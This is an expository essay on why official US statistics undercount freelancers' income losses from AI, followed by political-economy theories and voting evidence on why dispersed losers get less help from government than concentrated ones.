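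Researchers also use the forms on which clients report their payments to contractors, but these forms will cover fewer contractors under the tax law that Congress passed in July 2025. For payments made through 2025, a business had to file a form for any contractor it paid $600 or more in a year. The threshold is $2,000 for payments made from January 2026 and will rise with inflation from 2027.

Suppose a freelance designer had sixteen clients in 2025. Ten paid her $4,000 each and six paid her about $1,570 each, for a total of $49,400. In 2026 she has half as many of each. All sixteen clients filed forms reporting their 2025 payments, but only the five that pay $4,000 will file for 2026, and their forms will total $20,000. Her income fell by 50 percent, but the total on the forms fell by 60 percent. If another designer had the same sixteen clients in both years and lost no income, the forms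 would still show a 19 percent drop.

The change in the law could easily mislead a study of AI, and it comes just when economists would most like to compare one year with the next. Difference-in-differences would remove the error only if the comparison group depended equally on small payments. If designers have many small clients and construction contractors have a few large ones, designers' reported income will fall more than the contractors' in 2026, even if AI has taken none of the designers' work.

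A website that handles payments files a different form, which federal law requires only for people who receive more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions a year. Congress lowered this threshold to $600 in 2021, but the Internal Revenue Service kept postponing the change, and the 2025 law restored the old rule. If the designer had found all her work on Upwork and received fewer than 200 payments a year, the federal government might have received no form about her in either year.

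A freelancer still owes tax on everything she earns, so tax returns are a more reliable source than clients' forms. The change can affect returns too, because people tend to report a smaller share of income that no one else reports.

### The survey that counts contractors

The Contingent Worker Supplement, a set of extra questions in the household survey, is the only regular federal attempt to count independent contractors as such. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its *Supporting Statement for Contingent Work Supplement to the Current Population Survey*, a request to run it again, that no other federal survey collects comparable information.

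The Contingent Worker Supplement runs irregularly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026), it ran five times between 1995 and 2005, and then in May 2017, July 2023 and May 2025. Uber started and freelance websites became large businesses during the twelve-year gap after 2005.

The latest published figures are for July 2023, when independent contractors' share of workers was half a percentage point higher than in May 2017. The Bureau of Labor Statistics took sixteen months to publish them, and in July 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* contained nothing later. The 2023 interviews took place less than eight months after ChatGPT's release and six years after the previous survey, so comparing the two surveys would mix any early effect of AI with the effects of the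 pandemic.

For the July 2026 supplement, the Bureau proposed better questions about people who find work through an app or website. Interviewers would ask about the previous four weeks instead of one week, the kind of work, and the usual number of days and hours. They would also ask people who had no work at the time. The answers would include the designer's 15 hours if she used such a website, but probably not her earlier 40 hours, since most households in the July 2026 sample were not in the May 2025 sample.

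The ordinary monthly survey questions also miss many contractors because they describe themselves as employees. *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024), from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that this was true of about 1.8 million contractors in July 2023, or 15.4 percent of the total. They were identified as contractors only through a supplement's extra questions.

Abraham, Hershbein and colleagues nearly doubled the measured share of contractors by adding a follow-up question. They found that interviewers are especially likely to misclassify people who are young, have less education, are not white, hold several jobs or work few hours. The designer belonged to none of these groups when she worked 40 hours a week, but she belongs to the last now that she works 15. If she tells an interviewer that she works for a magazine, the interviewer may record her as a part-time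 employee. The data would then show one fewer contractor and one more employee, even though she is still a contractor and has only lost work.

### What this does to research on AI

The best-known American study of AI and jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, the study used records from ADP, a company that runs other businesses' payrolls. It found that since ChatGPT's release, employment had fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, but held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. With controls for other possible causes, the decline became noticeable only from 2024.

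The study counts employees, so it leaves out the designer. This omission matters because freelancers and employees can gain or lose work separately. If a company drops three freelancers and gives their work to an employee who uses a chatbot, its payroll doesn't change. Its payroll would shrink if it replaced an employee with a freelancer, even though it would still be paying a person to do the work.

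In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) points out that young people who do not get a payroll job may be freelancing or starting a business. The ADP study would count this as a fall in employment. Payroll studies can therefore miss freelancers' losses and overstate how many young people are out of work.

ADP has some records of contractors, which ADP Research has used to study gig work at more than 1.1 million employers. But these records cover only payments from ADP's own customers. If a freelance designer's payments from those customers halved, she might have lost work, or she might have found better clients that use another payroll company.

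Studies based on the household survey include freelancers, but mostly measure whether people have work. SIEPR updates one such study, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and finds that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is good evidence against mass joblessness from AI, but it is almost no help in judging what happened to the designer, who would have been counted as employed in both years.

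Another group of economists, at Yale's Budget Lab, found no unusual changes in the number of people in each occupation. This method would also miss the designer's loss, because she still counts as a designer with only 15 hours of work. Hours are a better test. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) mentions a study by Dominski and Lee that used the household survey and found shorter hours in occupations more exposed to AI. This is only a correlation, and it covers employees as well as freelancers, but hours are the only monthly measure that has changed for the designer.

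Surveys of businesses also miss lost freelance work when they ask only about employees. More than 95 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had not affected how many people they employed. The designer's clients could all truthfully say the same, because they never employed her. The Bureau's two main surveys on AI use cover only businesses with employees, so they don't measure freelancers' own use of AI either.

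A Brookings review of the research warns of "streetlamp bias", in which economists study the questions they have data for. Payroll records cover employees but mostly leave out freelancers. When a politician hears that AI has had little effect on employment so far, the statement may be correct and still leave out the people whose work clients could most easily replace.

### Would better data reveal a large loss?

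The government's data on the self-employed are poor, but the available data show self-employment growing in the occupations most exposed to AI. Palagashvili used the government's household survey to compare the ten most exposed occupations with the ten least exposed. Between 2022–23 and 2025, the number of people working for themselves without employees rose by 20 percent in the most exposed group and hardly changed in the least exposed.

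She also looked at business applications that gave no sign of plans to hire. From the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026, these rose by 26.8 percent in exposed sectors such as professional services and finance, and fell by 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade. She argues that more people can work alone because AI can do research, drafting and design that used to require colleagues. If she is right, official statistics are missing gains as well as losses.

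Palagashvili's figures, however, count people and applications, not income, so the designer counts as one self-employed worker in both 2025 and 2026, regardless of earnings. She acknowledges that the household survey also cannot show whether someone became self-employed because of a good opportunity or because no one would hire them. The occupations she treats as most exposed to AI include accountants, economists and management analysts, who may be doing well while copyeditors and designers are not.

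If AI had left a large share of exposed workers with no work at all, the household survey should have shown it. Partial losses of work could be much more common without showing up in the survey, though even these may be small in total.

Poor statistics may be only part of the reason for the weak political response. In 2020, states had no wage records for most self-employed people, but Congress let these workers certify their own loss of work and receive benefits. The pandemic was the obvious cause of those losses. AI's role is often harder to see, so officials now have more need of data to tell a real loss from a slow season.

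### What better measurement would cost

Most of the proposals start from existing surveys and records, but they differ in how much they would show about someone like the designer.

| Repair | Cost | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| A survey question about lost work | About $8,300 of respondents' time, plus the government's own costs | Her lost hours and what she thinks caused them, if she is in the sample |
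| Faster tax data | No new forms, but staff time and legal permission to use the records | Her halved income, perhaps a year sooner, with no cause |
| Data from freelance websites | Little to collect, but the companies must cooperate | Each lost contract within weeks, if it came through a website |
| Data on businesses' use of AI | Longer questionnaires, or reports from AI companies | That her clients had adopted AI, but not that they had stopped hiring her |

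The questions in the Contingent Worker Supplement take about three minutes, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics values the time of all 48,000 respondents at $49,944. At that rate, a single half-minute question would take up only about $8,300 of respondents' time, though interviewers, testing and analysis would add to the cost.

Palagashvili supports the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan bill that would add questions on AI use to the household survey and the Census Bureau's business surveys. Whether the household survey captured freelancers' lost work would depend on the wording. If an interviewer asked a freelance designer only whether she used AI, her answer would not show whether clients were using it instead of hiring her. Palagashvili also wants the questions to cover changes in duties, hours and work arrangements, which would come closer to capturing the loss. To record it, an interviewer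 would have to ask whether the designer had less paid work than a year ago and why. She might wrongly blame AI, but a few years of answers would at least show whether more freelancers were reporting lost work.

Even with perfect questions, the survey would reach only about 360 contractors in arts and media, a problem that a larger sample would solve. Tax records cover nearly all contractors in these fields. Clients must send in most of their forms by the end of January, so the government could in principle publish rough totals by occupation in the spring, after matching the forms with earlier returns. Since April 2026, Britain has required self-employed people with a turnover above £50,000 to send the tax authority figures every quarter, and the threshold is due to fall to £30,000 in 2027. A similar American rule would put a new burden on freelancers, many of whom would not welcome it.

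Palagashvili also proposes a regular series on new businesses that are unlikely to hire anyone, which the Census Bureau could build by linking records it already has. This would improve the count of people who start freelancing, but it would not cover the designer, who started years ago.

Freelance websites have the most detailed records, and participants in an American Economic Association session on measuring AI's effects discussed how to give researchers more access to such data. A website's records could show that the designer's small jobs disappeared first and that her larger clients stayed. But they would not include any clients she found elsewhere, and the company that runs the website would choose what to share.

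Data on AI use need the most improvement, even for their original purpose. Palagashvili reports that estimates of the share of businesses that used AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent, depending on the source and the definition. According to Goldschlag, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 10 to 17 percent when the Census Bureau changed its question from use "in the production of goods and services" to use "in any business function". He also notes that a large annual business survey is due to ask about spending on AI for 2025. If the same survey asked each business what it paid contractors, researchers could check whether firms that spent more on AI also cut their freelance budgets, without relying on data from one payments company's customers.

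Several popular proposals would miss the designer. Researchers want to link firms' answers about AI to their employees' wages, and some states are adding job titles and hours to employers' wage records. Both would greatly improve research on employees. A bill to make employers report layoffs caused by AI would not cover her either, because nobody laid her off. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* suggests how the Department of Labor's planned AI Workforce Research Hub could produce more frequent analysis, but analyzing payroll records more often would still leave freelancers out.

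Combining a survey question about lost work with faster tax data looks like the best value. The survey would suggest why a few hundred people had lost work, and the tax records would show whether incomes were falling across the whole occupation.

Every resident of Denmark has a personal number, which Statistics Denmark uses to link tax records, jobs, education and business ownership. The tax records include profits from self-employment, so an economist with permission could follow the annual incomes of nearly all Danish freelance designers rather than a small sample. Self-employed Danes can also join an unemployment insurance fund and claim benefits if they close their business, which creates another record.

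SIEPR describes a large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to records of this kind. AI had changed how people divided their time among tasks, but it had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. The study covered workplaces that adopted AI and their workers, so it does not show whether those workplaces bought less from freelancers. Researchers could use Denmark's records to look for falling freelance incomes in the first years after ChatGPT, but economists there, too, studied employees first.

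## Why would concentrated losers get more from government than dispersed ones?

With better statistics, officials would know how much income freelancers have lost, but governments do nothing about many losses they know of. Political economists usually explain this by asking who has a reason to press for help. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that large groups usually fail to pursue a common interest, even when every member knows that all would gain.

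### Olson's argument

Many social scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would act together for the same reason that one person looks after her own interests. Olson denied that this follows. His argument has four premises:

1. The members of a group all want something, such as a law, that would benefit each of them.
2. If anyone obtains it, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help.
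3. Each member contributes only if her own gain from contributing exceeds her own cost.
4. The group is so large that one contribution makes no noticeable difference, and no other member reacts if she withholds it.

If all four are true, nobody contributes and the group gets nothing.

A member contributes only if *p* × *v* > *c*, where *p* is how much her contribution raises the chance of success, *v* is what success is worth to her, and *c* is what she pays. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of a farmer who would gain from a tariff on imported crops. If the tariff passes, he will get the higher price whether or not he pays dues to a farm organization, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it passes.

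Suppose a bill would tax five AI companies $10 million each to repay 20,000 freelancers the $2,500 that each of them loses in a year. Either side can spend $400,000 on a lobbying campaign that moves the bill's chances of passing by 10 percentage points.

| | One AI company | One freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning (*v*) | $10 million | $2,500 |
| Contribution (*c*) | $400,000, the whole campaign | $20, an equal share of the campaign |
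| Effect on the chance of winning (*p*) | 10 percentage points | 0.0005 percentage points |
| *p* × *v* | $1 million | About 1 cent |

The company would pay for the whole campaign by itself, even though its four rivals would benefit for free. The freelancer would spend $20 to gain a cent. Yet if all 20,000 freelancers paid, they would spend $400,000 for an expected gain of $5 million, a much better bargain than the company's.

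The same arithmetic discourages the 1,000 workers at the closed plant. Each has $50,000 at stake and would owe $400 for the campaign, but contributing that $400 would bring her only about $5. A loss concentrated by person makes organizing less hopeless, but not enough to make contributing worthwhile. If plant workers get help and freelancers don't, Olson's four premises alone don't explain the difference.

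Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain even by paying for everything, as each AI company would here. In an "intermediate" group, no member would gain that way, but there are few enough members to notice who isn't helping, so they may or may not cooperate. Freelancers are a "latent" group, which is too large for one member to gain by paying for everything or for members to notice who isn't helping. Large groups are also harder to organize in the first place, because someone has to find the members and get them to agree. Olson ended his book with the groups that "suffer in silence", including consumers, taxpayers, migrant farm workers and white-collar workers.

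The third premise is the easiest to doubt. People vote, sign petitions and give money to causes even when their own contribution will change nothing. Olson answers that voting takes so little effort that people hardly notice it. He accepts that a group of altruists could act together but thinks this rarely matters where money is at stake. His claim about how people behave could be wrong even if the logic is right.

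### How large groups organize anyway

Doctors, farmers and union members do have powerful lobbies. Olson attributes this to selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A union may be able to make membership a condition of a job. American farm organizations deducted dues from the rebates farmers received from cooperatives. Medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. Lobbying is then a by-product, since a doctor who joins for the insurance also helps pay for a lobbyist.

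A freelancers' association could sell insurance too, but it would have to compete with insurers that don't lobby. Suppose it charges $320 for a policy that costs $300 to provide and spends the other $20 on lobbying. An ordinary insurer could offer the same policy for $300. The association will keep its members only if it offers something that rivals can't match, such as a group discount or referrals to good clients.

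Olson points out that the unemployed have no organization of this kind anywhere. They have no jobs for which a union could require membership, and no workplace where they meet. Freelancers are in much the same position, even apart from any legal limits on organizing. But the plant workers may have built a union while they were employed, and it can still lobby for them after the plant closes. On Olson's theory, having such an organization matters more than how much each worker loses.

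### Who would pay for the help

The people who would pay for a policy may also organize, so the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by how they distribute both benefits and costs, which gives four kinds of politics. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982) reviews the book in which Wilson set them out. The general examples below come from Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), and the AI examples are hypothetical.

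| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | General example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Telecommunications policy | Making AI companies pay large publishers for text |
| Concentrated | Dispersed | Client politics | River and harbor projects | A tax break for AI companies |
| Dispersed | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing a tax loophole | Taxing AI companies to compensate freelancers |
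| Dispersed | Dispersed | Majoritarian politics | Higher welfare payments | Compensating freelancers out of general taxes |

In the usual story about trade, imports badly hurt workers in a few factory towns and save every shopper a little money. A tariff to protect those workers is client politics, in which the supporters care a great deal and the people who pay barely notice. When AI replaces freelancers, the losers are dispersed, while some of the winners are large companies that sell AI. Taxing those companies to compensate freelancers would be entrepreneurial politics, so called because somebody, often an ambitious politician, has to take up the cause of unorganized people.

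Freelancers are politically more like the shoppers who pay for a tariff than the steelworkers who benefit from it, though each freelancer loses far more than a shopper does. The reversal is only partial, because many of the winners are small businesses that now pay less for a logo, and they are as dispersed as the freelancers. A program funded by general taxes would also leave no single company with $10 million to gain by fighting it.

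Wilson did not expect his four cases to explain everything, and he thought a single explanation of regulatory politics would be about as useful as a single explanation of disease. Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter for students of policy, replaces "concentrated" with "organized" because politics helps to determine who bears the costs and who benefits. In the chapter's count of nearly 14,000 interests with representatives in Washington in 2006, corporations made up 36 percent, occupational associations 5 percent and unions 1 percent. These numbers suggest that a company threatened by a bill is more likely than a group of workers to have a lobbyist already, though they do not measure influence.

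### Districts and distance

Olson's argument is mainly about group size, but legislators represent places. The political scientists Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt call a group geographically concentrated if its members are close together, and politically concentrated if most of them are in a few electoral districts. Film workers in Los Angeles may be close together but spread over a dozen congressional districts. Two factories at opposite ends of the country may employ large shares of the voters in two districts.

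Farmers can dominate a district even though they live far apart. Rickard (2020), in *Economic Geography, Politics, and Policy*, notes that almost everyone in many Great Plains communities works in farming, directly or indirectly. Rickard also contrasts two small groups of workers. American steelworkers are geographically concentrated, with most of them in three states, while the 99,800 people who worked in ready-mix concrete in 2018 were spread across the country.

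Freelancers are more like the concrete workers. If the million or so contractors in arts and media were spread evenly across the 435 House districts, they would be roughly three in every thousand constituents, and no representative would have needed their votes to win.

Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, give a formula for this in the case of tariffs. In their model, each legislator wants the tariff that is best for her district as a whole. For any given industry, that tariff is proportional to

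*γ* − 1/*D*,

where *γ* is the district's share of the industry's workers and *D* is the number of districts, all with equal populations. If an industry is spread evenly, *γ* equals 1/*D* everywhere and no legislator wants a tariff, because her constituents would lose as much as consumers as they gained as workers.

Compensation works similarly. A national tax that raises $50 million takes about $115,000 from the average House district. If the money goes to freelancers in every district, the average district gets about $115,000 back, so its representative has secured no net gain for it. If the money goes to the plant workers, their district pays about $115,000 and gets $50 million. Legislators may also consider need, not just the district's total, and freelancers probably cluster in cities such as New York and Los Angeles. A few members would therefore have more reason to help freelancers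 than this calculation implies.

Physical closeness may matter even where electoral districts don't. In *Geography, international trade, and political mobilization in US industries* (2000), Busch and Reinhardt asked whether it makes people with shared interests more likely to mobilize. Their *Industrial Location and Voter Participation in Europe* (2005) compares workers in trade-exposed industries across eight European Union countries, and over several years in the Netherlands. Those in physically concentrated industries were substantially more likely to vote, or to say they would, than those in dispersed ones. This held even where the whole country votes as one constituency.

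One likely reason is that people who see each other every day talk about a threat they share. Another possible reason is that towns with one big industry have stronger unions or differ in some other way that raises turnout. In either case, a freelancer who works alone at home lacks that advantage, and changing the electoral system would not give it to her.

The electoral system may still affect which groups governments help. Rickard argues that politicians have most reason to help geographically concentrated groups where each district elects one member by plurality, as in the United States. They have more reason to help groups spread across the country under proportional representation, in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States spent $80 billion rescuing Chrysler and General Motors. Sweden, which uses proportional representation,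 refused to rescue Saab, although 90 percent of its employees lived in one town.

These are only two countries, and General Motors was a far larger employer than Saab, so the electoral system may not explain the difference. But the argument implies that dispersed freelancers should do better in countries like Sweden, probably through general programs, since governments elected by proportional representation tend to spend relatively more on help for everyone who is out of work.

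### Neighbors who lobby

A group that does no lobbying may still gain from other people's lobbying. Lobbyists mostly approach politicians who already agree with them, which makes little sense if lobbying is a trade of money for policy changes, as many models assume. Serlin and You instead treat lobbying as free help. A steel company gives a friendly legislator information and does some of her staff's work, so she has more time and influence to use for other constituents too.

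If this is right, a weak industry should get higher tariffs when it shares districts with large industries that lobby a lot. Serlin and You measured this overlap for American manufacturing industries from 1989 to 2016. A large increase in overlap (two standard deviations) went with a tariff increase equal to 17 or 24 percent of the average tariff, depending on how they measured tariffs. The results were similar when they used only changes in overlap caused by redrawn district boundaries, which makes it less likely that some other feature of the industries was responsible. Overlap with other industries mattered substantially more than an industry's own concentration.

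An illustrator in Los Angeles might therefore benefit from living near film studios that lobby, even if she has never joined an organization. A copyeditor in San Francisco might benefit less. AI companies there may make her representative more influential, but the representative also has constituents whose jobs depend on those companies. The effect may also be weaker for freelancers seeking compensation than for industries seeking tariffs, because a tariff is a familiar request with an established procedure, while compensation for freelancers would need a new program.

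### People who do not know whether they will lose

Many freelancers cannot tell whether AI will take their work. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991) how such uncertainty can decide a vote. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that will give 60 of them $100 each and cost the other 40 $100 each. If everyone knew who would gain, it would pass by 60 to 40. Now suppose only 40 people know they will gain. Of the other 60, 20 will gain and 40 will lose, but none of them knows which. Each expects to lose about $33, so all 60 vote no, and the reform fails even though a majority would have gained from it.

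In trade, this bias toward the status quo can protect workers, because a government that wants to lower a tariff has to win over people who fear for their jobs. But no legislature had to vote before clients could use ChatGPT. Under the status quo, clients are free to replace freelancers at any time, so the same bias makes it harder to pass a law that would protect them.

Support for insurance, by contrast, could be widest before the losses happen, when no one knows who will bear them. Suppose that one in twenty of the 20,000 freelancers will lose a whole income of $50,000. Beforehand, each freelancer faces an expected loss of $2,500, and premiums of $2,500 each would cover all the losses. Many might think that worth paying, or at least want the government to share the cost. Afterwards, 1,000 people need the money, and the other 19,000 have less reason to pay.

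At that stage, however, a politician has no one to meet. Cameron's chapter cites "future victims of gun violence" as a badly organized group, because they do not yet know who they are. Whatcom Community College's *Public Economy*, an economics textbook, suggests that democracies probably favor identifiable people over anonymous ones. DeLong reports a related objection to Wilson's four cases from the law professor Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. A bill about AI and jobs could easily be such a case.

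### Do dispersed interests often win?

In *Strength in Numbers*, Trumbull (2012) argues that Olson's followers have misread history. In case studies of consumer, retail, credit, pharmaceutical and farm policy in several countries, he finds that dispersed interests quite often defeat industry. He thinks their main problem is persuading legislators that their aims are legitimate, which they can do without a large organization of their own. Activists, regulators and some companies form a "legitimacy coalition" around a story that connects their aims to a wider public interest, such as protection from harm or better access to goods.

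Other evidence shows that interests without a concentrated industry behind them can organize. Walker (1983) found that carmakers had lobbyists in Washington, as expected, but so did hundreds of other groups, including Friends of the Earth. *Power to the Partners* (Dwidar 2025) describes how a coalition of advocacy groups in Kansas defeated a 2022 constitutional amendment that would have let legislators ban abortion. These cases show that dispersed interests can win, but not how often, because groups that never formed don't get written about.

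A review of Trumbull's book in *Political Science Quarterly* agrees that dispersed interests win more often than a simple model predicts, but objects that Olson never denied that large groups can succeed. According to the reviewer, Olson held that they need selective incentives, ideology or social ties, and often asked why so many of them form. This fairly corrects the cruder versions of Olson's argument, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom says became known as the "zero contribution thesis". But it is a little generous to his 1965 book, which explains how large groups organize almost entirely through compulsion and private rewards.

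Whichever reading of Olson is right, freelancers differ from the consumers who win in Trumbull's account. Nearly everyone is a consumer, so a politician who helps consumers can hope for votes everywhere. Freelancers whose work AI can do are a small minority, and consumers may oppose them because they like cheap translations. A story about access to goods would therefore favor the AI companies. Freelancers would do better with a story about harm to the public, such as mistranslated medical instructions, and with allies such as publishers that want payment for their text. But the resulting law might pay only the publishers.

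### What each view predicts for freelancers

| View | Freelancers should get more help if | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | An association offers members something they can't get elsewhere | Lasting help won by freelancers who had no such association |
| Wilson | General taxes pay for it, or a politician adopts their cause | A tax on AI companies that passes easily without a champion |
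| Busch and Reinhardt | They work close together | Equal political activity among clustered and scattered freelancers |
| Serlin and You | They share districts with industries that lobby and do not oppose them | No extra help in districts where friendly industries lobby heavily |
| Fernandez and Rodrik | They already have a protection that only a new law can remove | Voters who give up such protections while unsure who will lose |
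| Trumbull | Allies connect their losses to a wider public harm | Repeated failure despite strong allies and a convincing story |

Olson's and Trumbull's views differ most clearly when a loss has an obvious cause, such as when a publisher drops 500 illustrators in an email that mentions AI. The email changes little on Olson's view, because each illustrator still gains almost nothing by paying for a campaign. Trumbull's view implies that it could matter a great deal, because it gives activists and reporters a story to tell.

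The pandemic benefits for self-employed workers fit Trumbull's view better, because the need seemed legitimate. But employees and businesses that already had lobbies were losing income too, so the self-employed may have benefited from other people's lobbying. Freelancers who lose work to AI while most other people keep their jobs would not have that advantage.

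## Do lost jobs change votes and policy?

People who never join a lobby can still vote. If the governing party loses votes when people lose their jobs, its politicians have a reason to prevent job losses or compensate the people affected, even when nobody lobbies for it. Voting could explain why governments neglect freelancers, whose job losses are dispersed, but only if concentrated losses change more votes than dispersed ones and those votes then change what governments do.

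### Jobs lost to imports

Much of the American evidence is about trade. The economist David Autor and colleagues (2020) estimated how much import competition each local labor market faced. Places that faced more became more politically polarized and moved toward Donald Trump in 2016, as Hertling and Bisbee (2023) recount in *Free Trade Attitudes and the Vote*.

In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) compared local job losses with changes in the president's share of the vote. Voters reacted much more strongly to jobs lost to foreign competition, especially when a company had moved the work abroad, than to the same number of jobs lost for other reasons.

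Margalit also found that between 2000 and 2004 the president lost fewer votes over trade-related job losses in areas where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for training and income support. If the aid caused the difference, compensating workers can help incumbents politically. But Hertling and Bisbee warn that local politics may affect who applies for this aid, since some politicians advertise it more than others. Areas with many certified workers may therefore have differed politically in other ways.

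### Losses in industrial hubs

Kim and Pelc (2026), in *Geography of Grievance*, come closest to testing whether concentration by place matters, because they compare job losses of equal size in industries that do and do not define a region. They divide the United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labor market, and sort businesses into 67 groups of related industries. For each industry in each zone they calculate a location quotient:

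*LQ* = (industry's share of local jobs) / (industry's share of national jobs).

If furniture makers employ 10 percent of a zone's workers but 0.5 percent of the country's, the quotient is 20. A zone is a furniture hub if its quotient for furniture is in the top tenth of all zones and is higher than its quotient for any other industry. The second condition is meant to pick out the industry that residents think of as their own. In Clyde, Ohio, for example, Whirlpool makes washing machines, sponsors the local sports team and employs several generations of the same families. Household appliances provided 13.6 percent of the jobs in the surrounding county in 2000.

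Kim and Pelc measure job losses as the number of workers named in petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance from 2000 to 2015 per 1,000 workers in the zone in 1999. They expect losses in a hub to matter more because people there know many others in the industry and see its decline as a decline of the region itself.

Three surveys of more than 7,300 Americans in total tested these ideas. In the first, from August 2021, workers said how many people from their high school worked in their industry. Workers in hubs knew more of these schoolmates. Workers who knew more of them were also more likely to hold politicians responsible for preventing layoffs, by about as much as union members were compared with other workers. This does not prove that knowing schoolmates in the industry caused the opinion, because people who stay in their home town will know more of them and may also expect different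 things from politicians.

In the second survey, from June 2023, respondents placed an average person from their area on a ten-rung ladder of social standing. They put that person lower if the area had lost jobs, particularly in its hub industry, even after Kim and Pelc allowed for where respondents placed themselves. In the third survey, people who thought their region had low standing were more attracted to a leader who breaks rules, accepts the use of force and helps local people "even if it upsets other people in the country". How people ranked themselves made no significant difference.

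Kim and Pelc compared each county's presidential vote in 2000 and 2016. The table gives the estimated effect of ten more petitioning workers per 1,000.

| Outcome | Losses in the hub industry | Equal losses in other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that politicians should prevent layoffs, on a ten-point scale | Up 0.12 to 0.13 | Up 0.02, which could be chance |
| Region's perceived standing, on a ten-rung ladder | Down 0.10 | Down 0.04 |
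| Republican share of the two-party vote | Up 0.38 to 0.49 percentage points | Down |

Losses outside the hub industry were therefore linked to a political shift, toward more support for Democrats. Kim and Pelc argue that voters see these losses as ordinary economic trouble and turn to the party that offers a stronger safety net, whereas people in a declining hub want their industry back, which right-wing populists promise. If they are right, dispersed losses produce more demand for compensation, which many freelancers would also want.

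The pattern also appeared within manufacturing alone, so it is not just a difference between factories and services. But it is still a correlation, and declining hubs could have moved toward Trump for reasons the study did not control for.

The categories are also less distinct than their names suggest. By this definition, 93 percent of commuting zones are a hub for some industry. The zone around Muskegon, Michigan, is in the top tenth for cars, with a quotient of 5.6, but it counts as a footwear hub because its quotient for footwear is 29.2. If a car-parts plant in Muskegon closed, the lost jobs would therefore count as outside the hub, though few people there would call them dispersed.

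In nearly every loss in the study, inside or outside a hub, a group of employees lost their jobs at an identifiable workplace and blamed trade. Of the five kinds of concentration, the study varies place, while the losses remain fairly concentrated by person, employer and cause. Even its workers outside hubs are much less dispersed than freelancers who each lose a few clients. If job losses in a dispersed industry move votes toward the Democrats, they may do so only when people notice a layoff.

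### What happens after a layoff notice

*From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, matches about 85,000 WARN notices to county election results from 1996 to 2024. Larger employers must give these notices before big layoffs. The data cover only 5 states in 1996, compared with 37 in 2016.

The study counts a county as having a sizable layoff event when its layoff notices over three months affect at least 50 workers and rank in the top 15 percent by share of the labor force, which in practice means at least 0.6 percent. The median event in the matched sample involved 206 workers, or 1.1 percent of the labor force, and came ten months before the next election.

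For each event, the economists chose up to four comparison counties in the same state that had similar turnout, past Republican votes, unemployment and size, but no sizable layoffs around that time. They used difference-in-differences to compare how votes changed in the two groups, whose votes had moved similarly in earlier elections.

The vote figures are percentages of all citizens old enough to vote, not just of those who voted. Republican votes fell by 0.32 percentage points and Democratic votes rose by 0.18, shifting the margin 0.50 points toward the Democrats. Turnout fell by 0.14 points, though a fall that small could be chance. In a county with 60,000 eligible voters, the shift in the margin is about 300 votes, roughly what a one-point rise in unemployment would produce.

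County totals cannot show whether people switched parties or stayed home, so the economists also used surveys of individual voters, matched to official turnout records. Switching between the parties seems to have hardly changed, but people who leaned Republican became 4.2 points less likely to vote relative to those who leaned Democratic. That estimate is imprecise and probably too high. If each party's supporters make up a little under half of eligible voters, a gap that large would move the margin by nearly 2 points, almost four times the shift in the election results.

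The effect was similar for layoffs outside manufacturing, which matters here because the work AI can do is mostly office work. It remained nearly as large, at 0.46 points, after the economists allowed for how many jobs firms in the county actually cut. The announcement itself may therefore affect voters, and freelancers lose work without one.

These results may be compatible with Kim and Pelc's finding that losses in hubs helped Republicans. The Cleveland Fed economists did not separate hub industries from others, and their average shift toward the Democrats resembles what Kim and Pelc found outside hubs. They also looked for changes after a particular announcement, while Kim and Pelc added up trade-related losses over a decade and a half, during which an industry could slowly disappear. Sorting the WARN notices into hub and non-hub layoffs would help show whether the type of industry or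 the length of time explains the different results.

### From votes to policy

Hernandez Martinez and colleagues found that the layoffs had no detectable effect on who won counties, races for the House of Representatives or statewide races. Only about 2 percent of the contests in affected counties were close enough for a half-point shift to reverse the county's result. The House comparison had only about 300 district elections, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Incumbents did not clearly lose support either. A governor who did nothing about a layoff could therefore expect little electoral harm.

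The economists also found that payments that respond automatically to hardship, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, later rose by about 0.5 percent per resident. Support that officials have more discretion over, mainly for education and training, did not rise. Both results were almost the same after accounting for changes in the county's votes. More people qualified for existing programs, but the economists found no sign that officials had changed policy because of the election.

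This counts against the simple claim that visible job losses bring a policy response and invisible ones do not. A mass layoff falls on particular people at one employer, in one place and at one time, and the employer has to announce it. If visibility were enough, these counties should have received more than existing law already provided. The result fits better with the possibility that governments rarely do much about any job loss. It also suggests a different explanation for the gap between employees and freelancers. Congress wrote unemployment insurance for employees long ago, so they get help after a layoff without having to win a new political fight each time.

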